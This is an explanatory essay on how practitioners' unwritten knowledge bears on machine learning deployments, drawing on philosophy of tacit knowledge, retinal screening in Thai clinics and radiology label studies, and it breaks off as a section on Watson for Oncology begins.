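# Practitioners' tacit knowledge and the failure of machine learning deployments

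## Tacit knowledge and the points where a model can lose it

Tacit knowledge is what people can do or recognise in their work but have not put into words or records, and sometimes cannot. A machine learning model is a program that developers fit to past records to predict outcomes or recommend actions in new cases. Hospitals, eye clinics and child protection offices have used such models to spot illness or rank risks. Some, including a sepsis alert in American hospitals and an eye-screening tool in Thailand, scored well in testing but disappointed the people who used them. This may be partly because practitioners (the nurses, doctors, call screeners and caseworkers who do the work) knew things that the records lacked and that nobody had asked about. It is harder to say how much this contributed, because models also fail for more ordinary reasons.

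The TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that several groups were trying to build in the 1970s, is a small, clear example of such a gap. The groups worked from circuit diagrams that were accurate but didn't give the length of the lead between a capacitor and the top electrode. The capacitor was about the size of a car battery, and a builder with only the diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The laser then failed to work. Physicists who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, because that was how the group did it. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) explains that the lead had to be short because a long one has too much inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current) for a high-voltage pulse. A builder could get this right by copying the group, without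 ever thinking about inductance.

### Three accounts of unwritten knowledge

The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote Polanyi (1962) in *Tacit Knowing*, and his first examples were bodily skills. A cyclist can keep upright without being able to say how, even while holding an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. Someone exercising a skill relies on many small particulars while attending to the whole they make up, and shifting attention to the particulars spoils the performance. For example, a player who looks at the bat misses the ball. Polanyi thought recognition worked the same way. Medical students can read lists of symptoms in a textbook, but the lists are useless until the students have learned to apply them at the bedside.

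Polanyi allowed that some tacit knowledge can be made explicit later. Motion studies can identify a few of the movements in a skill, though never all of them, and a learner still has to find the knack of combining them. People's reports about themselves are less dependable. Polanyi cited an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The participants came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, yet named the wrong ones when questioned. This should worry anyone who plans to learn how experts work by interviewing them. The usual wording of Polanyi's idea, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension*, as Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues note in their survey of the debate in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026).

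The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. His best-known argument was a regress. If acting intelligently always required consulting a fact first, nobody would ever act, because facts can also be consulted intelligently or stupidly, so each consultation would require another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes Carl Ginet's objection that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically, and so acts on a known fact without contemplating it. Philosophers called intellectualists go further and hold that knowing how to do something is itself knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of doing it works.

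Intellectualists have difficulty with the case of a pupil at the poolside. The instructor points to a swimmer and says that the pupil could swim like that. The pupil believes this, and it is true, but the pupil would still drown. Many intellectualists answer that the pupil knows the fact but does not grasp it in a practical way, a phrase their critics find obscure. Both sides have to account for the observation that telling someone a true sentence does not give them the ability, and this observation matters more than the dispute to anyone installing software.

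Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, sorts tacit knowledge by what stands in the way of writing it down. Relational tacit knowledge, such as the position of the capacitor, could be written down, but nobody took the trouble or nobody realised that outsiders would need it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins treats this kind as the key to telling the others apart. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. In an example that Polanyi used, a doctor practising percussion taps a patient's chest and judges what lies beneath from the sound and the feel under the fingers. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living or working there. According to the summary of Collins's book at Chicago Reference, riding a bicycle takes both somatic and collective knowledge, because balance is somatic, while finding a way through traffic draws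 on what a society's road users expect of each other.

Collins illustrates collective knowledge with a case from gravitational-wave physics. He sent a small group of physicists a paper by a university professor who argued that the standard detectors could not work. One of them praised the text, the equations and the figures, but the group still recognised it as a fringe paper and chose not to study it further. Their reasons included never having heard of the journal or the author, something in the style, and a sense that papers against relativity were outdated. Collins and Thorne point out that only one of the reasons, the way the journal's authors cited each other, looks like something a person could turn into an index, and that nobody would know where to set the cut-off.

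A project can recover relational knowledge by questioning practitioners and watching them work, though Collins and Thorne warn that people create more of it as they invent new ways of doing things, so one round of interviews is not enough. Practitioners may never put somatic knowledge into words, but a machine can sometimes reproduce the performance. Collective knowledge is the hardest to capture because it changes with the group that holds it.

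### Plans, rules and the expert systems of the 1980s

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, showed how much of the work is missing from the protocols, manuals and flow charts that workplaces write. She filmed pairs of people using a photocopier for the first time with the help of a computerised assistant, which its designers had built around a plan for each copying job. In her transcripts she separated what the users said and did from what the machine could register, which was little more than pressing buttons and opening covers. When users strayed from the plan in ways the machine could not register, it displayed the next instruction for a situation they were not in. Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that people draw on plans as they act, but that plans do not determine what they do. A canoeist, for example, may study the rapids from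 above and choose a line, but once in the water responds to the current.

An expert system was a program that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Getting the rules out of the specialist was so slow that the field called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years in laboratories that built these programs. *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) describes builders who typically interviewed a single expert, away from the work, and took the answers to be the knowledge. When the answers were vague or inconsistent, the builders tended to blame the expert. Few watched the expert work. Forsythe also found that they described their own jobs in the same selective way, as writing programs and solving problems, and left out the meetings, messages and machine upkeep that filled much of their day.

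Forsythe's account explains at most part of the decline of expert systems, which had other problems, such as the difficulty of keeping thousands of rules consistent. But it closely fits Polanyi's shock experiment. An interviewer who asks an expert for rules will get them, but may have no way to tell whether the expert uses them.

### Whether language models can hold tacit knowledge

With machine learning, a developer can train a model on a large stock of scans that radiologists have already judged, without interviewing radiologists about their rules. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, extend this approach to vast quantities of text on every subject. Researchers now disagree about whether such a model can hold tacit knowledge, and the two sides mean different things by the term.

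Collins and Thorne think not, at least for collective tacit knowledge. They argue that physicists form the judgements by which they set a fringe paper aside in conversation within small, closed groups, whereas language models have only what somebody wrote down. In related work, *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of models to write up an invented discovery for a physics journal, in which the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models objected that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that the signal from so heavy a black hole would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. The researchers grant that composing such prompts took unusual expertise. A more serious difficulty is that both facts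 are in the published literature, so the models' failure to apply them is weak evidence about knowledge that nobody wrote down.

Collins and Thorne also say that language models are at doctoral level in searching the literature but not in original thought. The claim about original thought is now out of date, since Chuma and colleagues cite a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, found in July 2026 with the AI model Fable. Collins and Thorne's narrower point about unwritten talk still holds, because a brief calculation can confirm the counterexample but can't settle whether the nurses on a particular ward will put up with an alert.

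Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes the opposing view that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. For Davies, tacit knowledge is a rule that causes a system's behaviour without being explicitly represented in the system, and it must meet three conditions. First, the inputs and outputs must stand for something, as words do. Second, one internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that depend on the same fact, so that a model completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" with "Paris" through the same mechanism instead of from separately memorised answers. Third, those inputs must share some feature that directs them to the mechanism. Davies believed that neural networks fail this last condition because they represent the same word differently in each context. Budding relaxes it for language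 models, requiring only that inputs with similar meanings lie close together in the numerical space where the model represents them.

Her main evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who altered the internal weights of an early model, GPT-J, to change single facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The changes carried over to most paraphrases and left most unrelated facts alone, as expected if a common mechanism were at work. Budding rightly calls this evidence preliminary. Other researchers later found that edits in different parts of the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the method had located the fact.

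The location of the Eiffel Tower is very well documented, so it is not tacit in Collins's sense, which concerns what people never put into text. Davies's definition concerns how a system stores what it has taken in, so Budding and Collins could both be right. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the middle position that models pick up implicit rules and cultural nuance from large bodies of text and could help people put their own unspoken ideas into words. Even so, if a particular hospital's local practice, such as an agreement between the day and night shifts, was never in the developers' data, someone has to tell the system about it or the system has to learn it on site.

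### Labels, inputs, setting and decision

A project can lose practitioners' knowledge at four points: the labels, the input data, the setting where the model is used, and the decision that follows its output. Suppose that a clinic wants a model to flag patients who are likely to need urgent hospital care within a week.

The label is the recorded outcome or expert judgement that developers train a model to reproduce. They also score the model against it. Here they choose hospital admission because the records contain it. Every nurse in the clinic knows that when the wards are full, doctors send home people they would otherwise admit. The predictions of a model that reproduces admissions will therefore reflect how full the wards were as well as how ill the patients were, and testing it against the same records will not reveal this.

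Even when the label is sound, the input data can leave out information that a practitioner uses. A nurse may worry because a usually talkative patient has gone quiet, but the form has no field for that. Polanyi describes how investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice. Fuchs hesitated, and recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking about. The cue was in the man's movement, so more photographs would not have supplied it.

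Developers may also miss what staff know about the setting, such as the order in which things happen, who is in the room and which screen people look at. Developers usually test a model on complete records, long after the event, while in the clinic the blood results may come back an hour after the patient has left. Like the designers of the photocopier Suchman studied, they may have planned for a sequence of events that differs from what happens in practice.

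The last point is the decision. A flag on a screen helps only if someone acts on it, and that person needs time, authority and some idea of what to do. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about systems that advise on treatment. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing workflow, while the AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. The sample is small, and 18 of the 26 clinicians invited declined, eight of them for lack of time. Interviews also capture only what people are able to say. Still, the mismatch matters because the experts' performance figures do not cover what happens after an alert.

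### What the accuracy figures measure

Most of these models give each case a score, and the system raises an alert or recommends action when the score is above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, or how often a nurse who answers an alert finds a real case.

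AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures how well the model ranks people, but because it uses no threshold, it does not show how many alerts a clinic will get.

The table continues the invented case, with 1,000 patients each time.

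| Situation | True cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 20 | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Higher threshold | 20 | 50% | 98% | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Lower threshold, sicker patients | 100 | 80% | 90% | 80 | 90 | 47% |

The first two rows describe one model with one AUROC. Raising the threshold spares the nurses 78 false alerts and costs them six patients whom the lower setting would have caught. Whether that is a good trade depends on how long an alert takes to check and what happens to a patient whom the system misses, and the staff are likely to know more about both than the developers do. In the last row only the patients have changed, and PPV has more than tripled. The arithmetic behind it is:

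PPV = (sensitivity × share of true cases) ÷ (sensitivity × share of true cases + (1 − specificity) × share of non-cases)

When true cases are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so even if a model has reasonably good sensitivity and specificity, most of its alarms are false. All of these measures also depend on the label being correct. If it is wrong, they measure how well the model reproduces the mistake.

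### Attributing a failure

After a disappointing deployment, someone will often say that the nurses could have warned the project team. Supporting that criticism requires evidence that people on site knew something that would have predicted the failure, and that the project gave them no way to pass it on to someone who could change the system.

Evidence from before the failure, such as minutes, emails or an observer's field notes, is much stronger than what people recall afterwards, because hindsight leads them to overstate what they foresaw. The knowledge also has to be specific. "This will never work here" is too vague, whereas "half our patients give a neighbour's phone number" lets a designer predict that automated follow-up calls will go wrong, and how. A fair count also includes the many failures that practitioners predict but that never happen. A trial period, a practitioner on the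 design team or a feedback form would each qualify as a route for this knowledge, provided that somebody with the power to make changes reads what practitioners report.

Deployments can fail for four reasons other than lost knowledge, and each leaves different evidence. A weak model does badly even on held-back records from the place where its developers built it. If the population has changed, the model does well on those records but worse on external validation, meaning a test on data from a place or period that the developers did not use. Refitting it to local records should then restore much of its accuracy. Poor infrastructure causes missing inputs and failed connections, but the model does well whenever the data arrive. Wrong incentives are the easiest to confuse with lost knowledge, because in both cases somebody knew about the problem and nothing changed. With wrong incentives, however,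 the warning reached a person who could act on it but had a reason not to, such as a contract to honour or a target to meet.

These causes overlap. If a clerk had known for years that the clinic's scanner produced poor images, the system failed both because the equipment was inadequate and because nobody listened to the clerk. Anyone explaining the failure then has to determine whether listening would have changed anything. If the clinic could not afford another scanner, the clerk's warning could not have made the system work, though it might have persuaded the clinic not to install the system.

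## Observing the work before installing a tool: retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. Health services therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer those who may need treatment. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, 200 of them retinal specialists. Half of the ophthalmologists work in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. The health ministry set up a national screening programme in 2013 and aimed to reach 60% of patients. In its first years the programme reached fewer than half, partly because it lacked trained people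 to grade the photographs.

### The photographs that the 2019 validation left out

Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested whether a Google system could do the grading. The system, a neural network, grades the severity of retinopathy in a photograph and judges whether the photograph is clear enough to grade. The team ran it on archived photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 of Thailand's health regions. This was an external validation, because Google had built the system with data from other populations. The team compared the system's grades with those of the seven ophthalmologists, five nurses and one technician who did the job for the programme, and retinal specialists settled the disagreements.

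For moderate or worse retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 97% against 74% for the human graders, and its specificity was 96% against 98%. The specialists had reviewed only a small sample of the images on which the system and grader agreed, which inflated both sensitivities. After correcting for this, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues estimated that the system was still much more sensitive than the graders, at 86% against 61%.

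These results cover 25,326 gradable images. The team had started with nearly 30,000 and excluded 4,595, about 15%, because the system, the regional grader or both judged them ungradable. They acknowledged that this may have inflated the system's performance. They had assumed a 20% ungradable rate when planning the size of the study. Before the system entered a clinic, Google therefore had a fair idea of how many photographs would be unusable. Excluding them is normal when measuring grading accuracy, but in a clinic someone still has to decide what to do for a patient whose photograph is unreadable.

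### Rejected photographs in eleven clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. They made regular visits over eight months in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

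In the old routine, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes, took a first look and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, who usually worked elsewhere. Nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and answers typically came back one to two weeks later. When an image looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and got a recommendation within days or sometimes hours. These nurses were already sorting patients by urgency, though their skill varied. Most felt able to tell whether retinopathy was present but not how severe it was. One told Beede and colleagues, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," which is very close to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge. Several hoped the system would teach them to grade better or support them when doctors dismissed their readings.

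The system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes. Google had designed it to reject any photograph below a quality cut-off, because blur or a dark patch can hide signs of disease. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Room light matters because the pupil shrinks in a bright room, and unless staff widen it with drops, too little of the camera's flash reaches the retina. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

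Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse had seen no sign of disease. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes lost time retaking or editing a photograph to get it past the cut-off. Uploads were also a problem, because the system ran on remote servers and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since six in the morning, in a clinic that screened only ten people in the first two hours.

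The rule that patients with ungradable images be referred to a hospital was part of the study's protocol, so the team could change it without changing the model. After observing the clinics, they had eye specialists review each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures.

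### From rejected images to referred patients

An invented example shows why the accuracy figures did not reveal this. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients have retinopathy that needs a specialist, and the system has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for patients whose photographs it accepts. The clinic refers every patient whose photographs the system flags or rejects. The disease is equally common among patients with accepted and rejected photographs. Patient counts are averages, so they can include fractions.

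| Patients rejected, per 100 | Flagged for disease | Total referred | Referred with disease | Referred without disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 22.2 | 9.1 | 13.1 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 30.8 | 9.2 | 21.6 |
| 40 | 8.1 | 48.1 | 9.4 | 38.7 |

If R is the number of patients rejected, the total is:

Referrals per 100 patients = R + (100 − R) × 0.135

A published study would report the same sensitivity and specificity for every row. But when the system rejects 20 of 100 patients, referrals more than double. The clinic sends 17 more healthy people to hospital and finds almost no extra disease.

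The table counts patients, whereas the Thai figure of more than a fifth counts images, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose the system rejects 20% of images, each patient has one photograph per eye, and one rejected photograph is enough for a referral. If rejections occur at random, 36% of patients will have at least one (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If both of a patient's photographs are always rejected together, the share is 20%. The true share probably lies between these, because a bright room or a clouded lens tends to affect both eyes. If a referral required both photographs to be rejected, the random case would give only 4%.

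Retakes also lower the rate. If attempts failed independently, three per eye would leave fewer than 1% of eyes ungradable, but another attempt in the same bright room will often fail for the same reason. Estimating hospital trips from a rejection rate therefore requires knowing the referral rule and the number of attempts.

### Whether the rejected photographs were usable

Nurses were most frustrated when they believed that a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. If they were usually right, the cut-off was too strict, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2019 validation, specialists reviewed about 1,000 images that the system and the regional grader disagreed about whether they could be graded, and sided with the system 71% of the time. The system had accepted some of those images and the grader had rejected them, so the result does not show whether the system rejected too many.

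People also disagree about which images are gradable. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports that individual readers in an urban remote-reading programme called between 3% and 27% of retinal images ungradable. It also cites a finding that about half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease of some kind. A cataract, for example, can spoil a photograph and is itself a reason to see a doctor. If that finding holds for Thailand, the extra referrals would uncover more illness than in the invented example, although much of it would not be retinopathy.

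A nurse's reading of the retina is not a safe basis for sending a patient home. The regional graders in the validation all had at least two years' experience, yet they missed about a quarter of the images that warranted referral. Their sensitivity ranged from 41% in one region to 91% in another. Having a specialist review rejected images, which the Thai team adopted, is better than letting the nurse overrule the system, if the specialist has time.

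The choice of cut-off affects who bears the consequences of errors. Google set it high to protect the accuracy of the grading that follows, although a clinic could in principle ask for a lower one. *Beyond Blur* (2026), which concerns photographs that patients send to skin doctors, takes the opposite approach. Its filter must let through at least 90% of usable photographs, on the grounds that rejecting a good one may deny the patient care, while passing a bad one mostly wastes a doctor's time. At that setting, it would stop only about half of the unusable photographs in the hardest test. This makes sense when a doctor will look at every image that passes, but it would be riskier in a clinic where software alone tells the patient that nothing is wrong.

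### Later studies in Thailand and India

The accuracy study that ran alongside the fieldwork, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), appeared two years later. It screened 7,940 patients for inclusion at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, and analysed 7,651. The system gave its result immediately, and regional retinal specialists, known as over-readers, checked every image as a safety measure. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the over-readers, and specificity was almost identical, at 95.4% and 95.5%.

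The model was therefore reasonably accurate even in working clinics, though these figures again leave out the ungradable images. The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%. That total includes people with retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema), ungradable images or poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many trips were unnecessary. It is still a heavy load for a country with 200 retinal specialists.

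The Aravind hospitals in southern India have used the same system since 2019. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it after it had screened more than 600,000 people. Three American ophthalmologists graded each of 4,537 photographs, one per patient, sampled at random about once a quarter from 45 sites. On gradable images, sensitivity for severe or worse retinopathy was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The system graded four severe cases as moderate, but that was enough for a referral, so it missed none outright. Because only 3.7% of patients had disease this severe, the positive predictive value was 50.7%. The study included only images on which all three graders reached agreement, which probably removed some of the hardest.

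The system still rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists, so it turned away at least 351 photographs that they could read. It rejected about a third of the photographs of patients over 60. Staff at these sites could take up to three photographs of each eye and then use drops to widen the pupil, but one ungradable eye still meant a referral. The sample consists of single images, so it does not show how many people travelled because of such a referral.

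Two other Indian studies tested systems on photographs that field workers with little training took with handheld cameras. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* concerns a commercial product built on hospital images of dilated eyes. In 11,199 people, its sensitivity was 72% and its specificity 86%. It also accepted about a third of the eyes that human graders considered ungradable, the opposite mistake from the one that frustrated the Thai nurses. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a new system trained on field workers' own photographs, which reached 94% sensitivity and 96% specificity. The comparison favours the second system, because its developers used cross-validation, testing it on held-back parts of the same collection rather than on photographs from somewhere new. Even so, a gap this large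 suggests that it helps to train on the kind of image that staff will take. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* gives similar advice, based on the company's experience of putting its system into clinics.

### Rollouts by 2026

*AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Retinal Physician, 2026) reports that most national programmes have not adopted automated screening, although Singapore runs a semi-automated system nationwide and Scotland adopted automated triage in 2011. In the British studies that the review describes, every case the software flags goes to a human grader first, so a doubtful photograph takes some of the grader's time but does not burden the patient. The review also reports that the system in the Thai prospective study rejected 8% to 39% of images. If that range reflects differences between clinics, a manager could have learned very little about any one clinic from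 the average of a fifth.

In New Zealand, a pilot project took mobile cameras to seven primary care practices serving Pacific communities and trained lay health workers to use them. Dobson, Jin and Whittaker (2026), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand*, report that the software could not use slightly flawed photographs and that some patients may have had to come back. The health workers needed several weeks of on-site help before they felt confident. Older hospital software could not share images between services, and staff had to enter each patient's next screening date by hand. Dobson, Jin and Whittaker write that project teams often discover such problems only when they go through the old and new steps in detail, and they believe a full launch without the pilot would probably have failed. They are insiders and give no counts, but their account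 shows that teams were still running into the same kind of problem six years after Google's researchers had published their findings from Thailand.

Thailand has not abandoned AI retinal screening. Its Department of Medical Services has registered a trial, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, whose two interventions are screening by AI and screening by healthcare staff.

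### Lost knowledge or a successful pilot

*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) attributes the Thai problems to a poor understanding of how the clinics worked, and argues that nurses and patients could have prevented them. This goes further than the evidence, because the nurses complained about rejected images after the system arrived. Their complaints do not show that anyone had predicted the problem, which the test for lost knowledge requires. A nurse could have described the lighting and the rush, but the quality cut-off was in Google's software and the 15% figure in its data. Predicting the problem required both kinds of knowledge, which nobody had yet combined.

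The cost of travel comes closest to passing the test. Nurses who see the same patients every year are likely to know who can get to a hospital and who can't, and the original protocol didn't account for this. The slow uploads were an infrastructure problem that a technician could have found by testing the connection. Lighting falls in between, since a better room would have fixed it but somebody had to see the room first. The fieldwork also gave nurses a way to reach people who could make changes, and the team did change the protocol, so the nurses' knowledge was used, though late.

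This supports the objection that the Thai case was a successful pilot that the press reported as a failure. Patients had agreed to take part in a supervised study designed to find such problems before a wider launch. The study found them, and the system later matched or beat specialists on accuracy. MIT Technology Review's full headline contrasted the laboratory with real life, but the article also described a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and whom Beede called "unstoppable" with the tool.

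The objection is right about the model and the purpose of the study, but it is too generous if it means that the screening service was a success. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a comment on the nine-site study, calls the study's main benefits "implied but unproven", including the hope that patients who get a result on the spot are more likely to go to their referral. It adds that specialist care may not be available for the extra patients whom screening finds. A randomised trial elsewhere, cited by Retinal Physician, gives some support to the hope about referrals. All the young people offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, against 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. But completing an examination is not the same as getting treatment, and no published count shows how many Thai patients made needless trips before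 the protocol changed, or how many patients the change spared such trips.

### How to observe a clinic before installing a system

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each part addresses a problem in the cases above. The observers should start before the software arrives, so they can compare the new routine with the old one. They should pick clinics that differ, including the one with the worst room, the one with the slowest connection and the one farthest from a hospital.

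Observers should first shadow whoever takes the photographs, for whole sessions and on the busiest day of the week. They should also accompany patients from arrival to result and, if the patients agree, on the journey to hospital. The specialist who reads the images and the clerk who books appointments should be observed too, because a new system changes their workload. Interviews can help explain why people work as they do, but the builders of expert systems found that people leave out much of their work when asked about it.

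For each patient, the observers record the number of attempts per eye, the lighting, the time taken, whether the attempts failed for one eye or both, and what happened next. They write down the nurse's own reading before anyone sees the system's output, and a specialist later grades the same image without seeing either result. This tests the nurse and the software on equal terms. The observers should also ask staff to predict what will go wrong, and record every prediction, including those that turn out to be false.

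Next, the team runs the software on the clinic's photographs without showing the results to staff or patients, so nobody travels because of a result. This gives each clinic's rejection rate per patient. The findings can then lead to specific changes.

| Finding | Change to make before launch |
|---|---|
| Most failures happen in bright rooms | Darken the room or move the camera |
| Most failures are in older patients | Offer drops to widen the pupil, with staff trained to use them |
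| Specialists can read many rejected images | Lower the cut-off, or have a specialist review each image before referral |
| Uploads take longer than the gap between patients | Process images on site, or send results later |
| Nurses retake photographs many times to get a result | Limit the attempts and tell staff what to do after the last one |

Findings that should stop the launch until the team has fixed the cause include that the system passes unreadable photographs as healthy, since those patients will go home reassured, and that the hospital can't see everyone the clinic would refer. If the hospital has room for 20 referred patients out of every 100 screened, then with the accuracy and disease rate in the invented example, the clinic would exceed that limit once the system rejected more than about 7 patients in 100. The team should work out this number with the hospital and agree on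 who can call off the launch before the trial begins, because a manager with a screening target will find it harder to accept such a limit once the cameras are in place.

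## Choosing what the model is trained to predict

The retinal system in the Thai clinics was trained to predict a fairly good label. Specialists grade retinopathy on a severity scale, most of what they need is visible in the photograph, and other specialists can check the grade. Many other expert judgements draw on far more than one image, and for these developers have to decide which recorded fact to treat as the right answer.

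Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow on a mammogram. She compares it with last year's image, sees that the patient's mother had breast cancer, and asks a colleague, who finds the shadow more worrying than she does. She orders an ultrasound, then writes "probably benign, repeat in six months". A developer who needs a one or a zero for each image enters a zero, the same label a clearly normal image gets. The label omits the radiologist's doubt, the extra test, the family history and the colleague's disagreement.

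Mistakes in the labels also distort the model's test results. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 women have cancer and the labels come from radiologists who missed 12 of the cancers. A model that finds all 100 cancers will appear to have raised 12 false alarms, while a model that copies the radiologists' labels exactly will get a perfect score.

### Five radiology tools at one hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed the radiology department of a large American hospital for 11 months in 2019 as it decided whether to adopt five AI tools, all of which had impressive published results. They sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and interviewed the managers, most of whom were also practising radiologists. The "ground truth" in the title is the developers' term for the labels.

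| Tool | Reported performance | Developers' labels | Labels in the hospital's own pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlining | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three tumour regions | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
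| Mammogram reading | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's diagnosis |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88, about 0.05 above experts | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after one year | Mostly one radiologist's assessment |

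The figures are AUROCs or similar measures. For the brain tool, the measure was the overlap between its outline and the expert's.

The managers began with these numbers. They then checked who had labelled the data and how experienced the labellers were, and ran pilots on the hospital's own images. All five tools disappointed them. The brain tool's outline included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

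To find an explanation, the managers compared how the labels were produced with how radiologists work. The radiologists in the mammogram tool's study had not seen the patients' earlier images, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with a model that was given only one image. The profession considers it malpractice not to check earlier images. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and left out clinical facts that the hospital's radiologists considered essential. Radiologists use different reference atlases to assess bone age, so the developers' experts may have learned a different method than the hospital's radiologists did.

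The managers then began to doubt their own labels. When they put the senior neuroradiologist's tumour outline on a screen, they argued over whether it was any good and described several ways they would have drawn it themselves. A manager working on the bone age tool admitted having no idea how good the hospital's experts were. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the labels contained the experts' conclusions ("know-what") but left out the "know-how" they use to reach a conclusion firm enough to act on.

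The study explains what the labels lacked better than it explains the poor pilots. It describes the pilot results through the managers' reactions and gives no accuracy figures. For the two breast tools, the hospital mostly checked results against one radiologist's opinion, whereas the developers had used biopsies or a year's follow-up, so some of the apparent errors may have been the radiologist's. Another tool's outline included the scalp, which suggests that the hospital's images differed from the carefully prepared research images on which the developers had trained it. Some of the missing know-how was also not tacit. A developer could have asked about the rules that every radiologist must follow, such as checking earlier images.

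The two published accounts of the mammogram tool also conflict about the source of its validation labels. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, write that a panel of radiologists supplied each label after looking at a single mammogram, whereas the 2021 paper lists biopsies. If the labels came from biopsies, the lack of earlier images weakens the claim that the tool beat radiologists but does not affect the labels.

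Three of the tools still went forward. The managers thought their existing methods for measuring tumours and bone age were poor enough that an imperfect tool could help. The chest tool would only reorder the queue, and a radiologist would still read every image. For this use, the managers themselves changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which altered how many patients moved up the queue. The future of the two breast tools was less clear.

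### One hospital's preferences as labels: Watson for Oncology

In 2012 IBM agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train a system that would recommend cancer treatments. IBM began selling it abroad a few years later as Watson for Oncology. For each patient, Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

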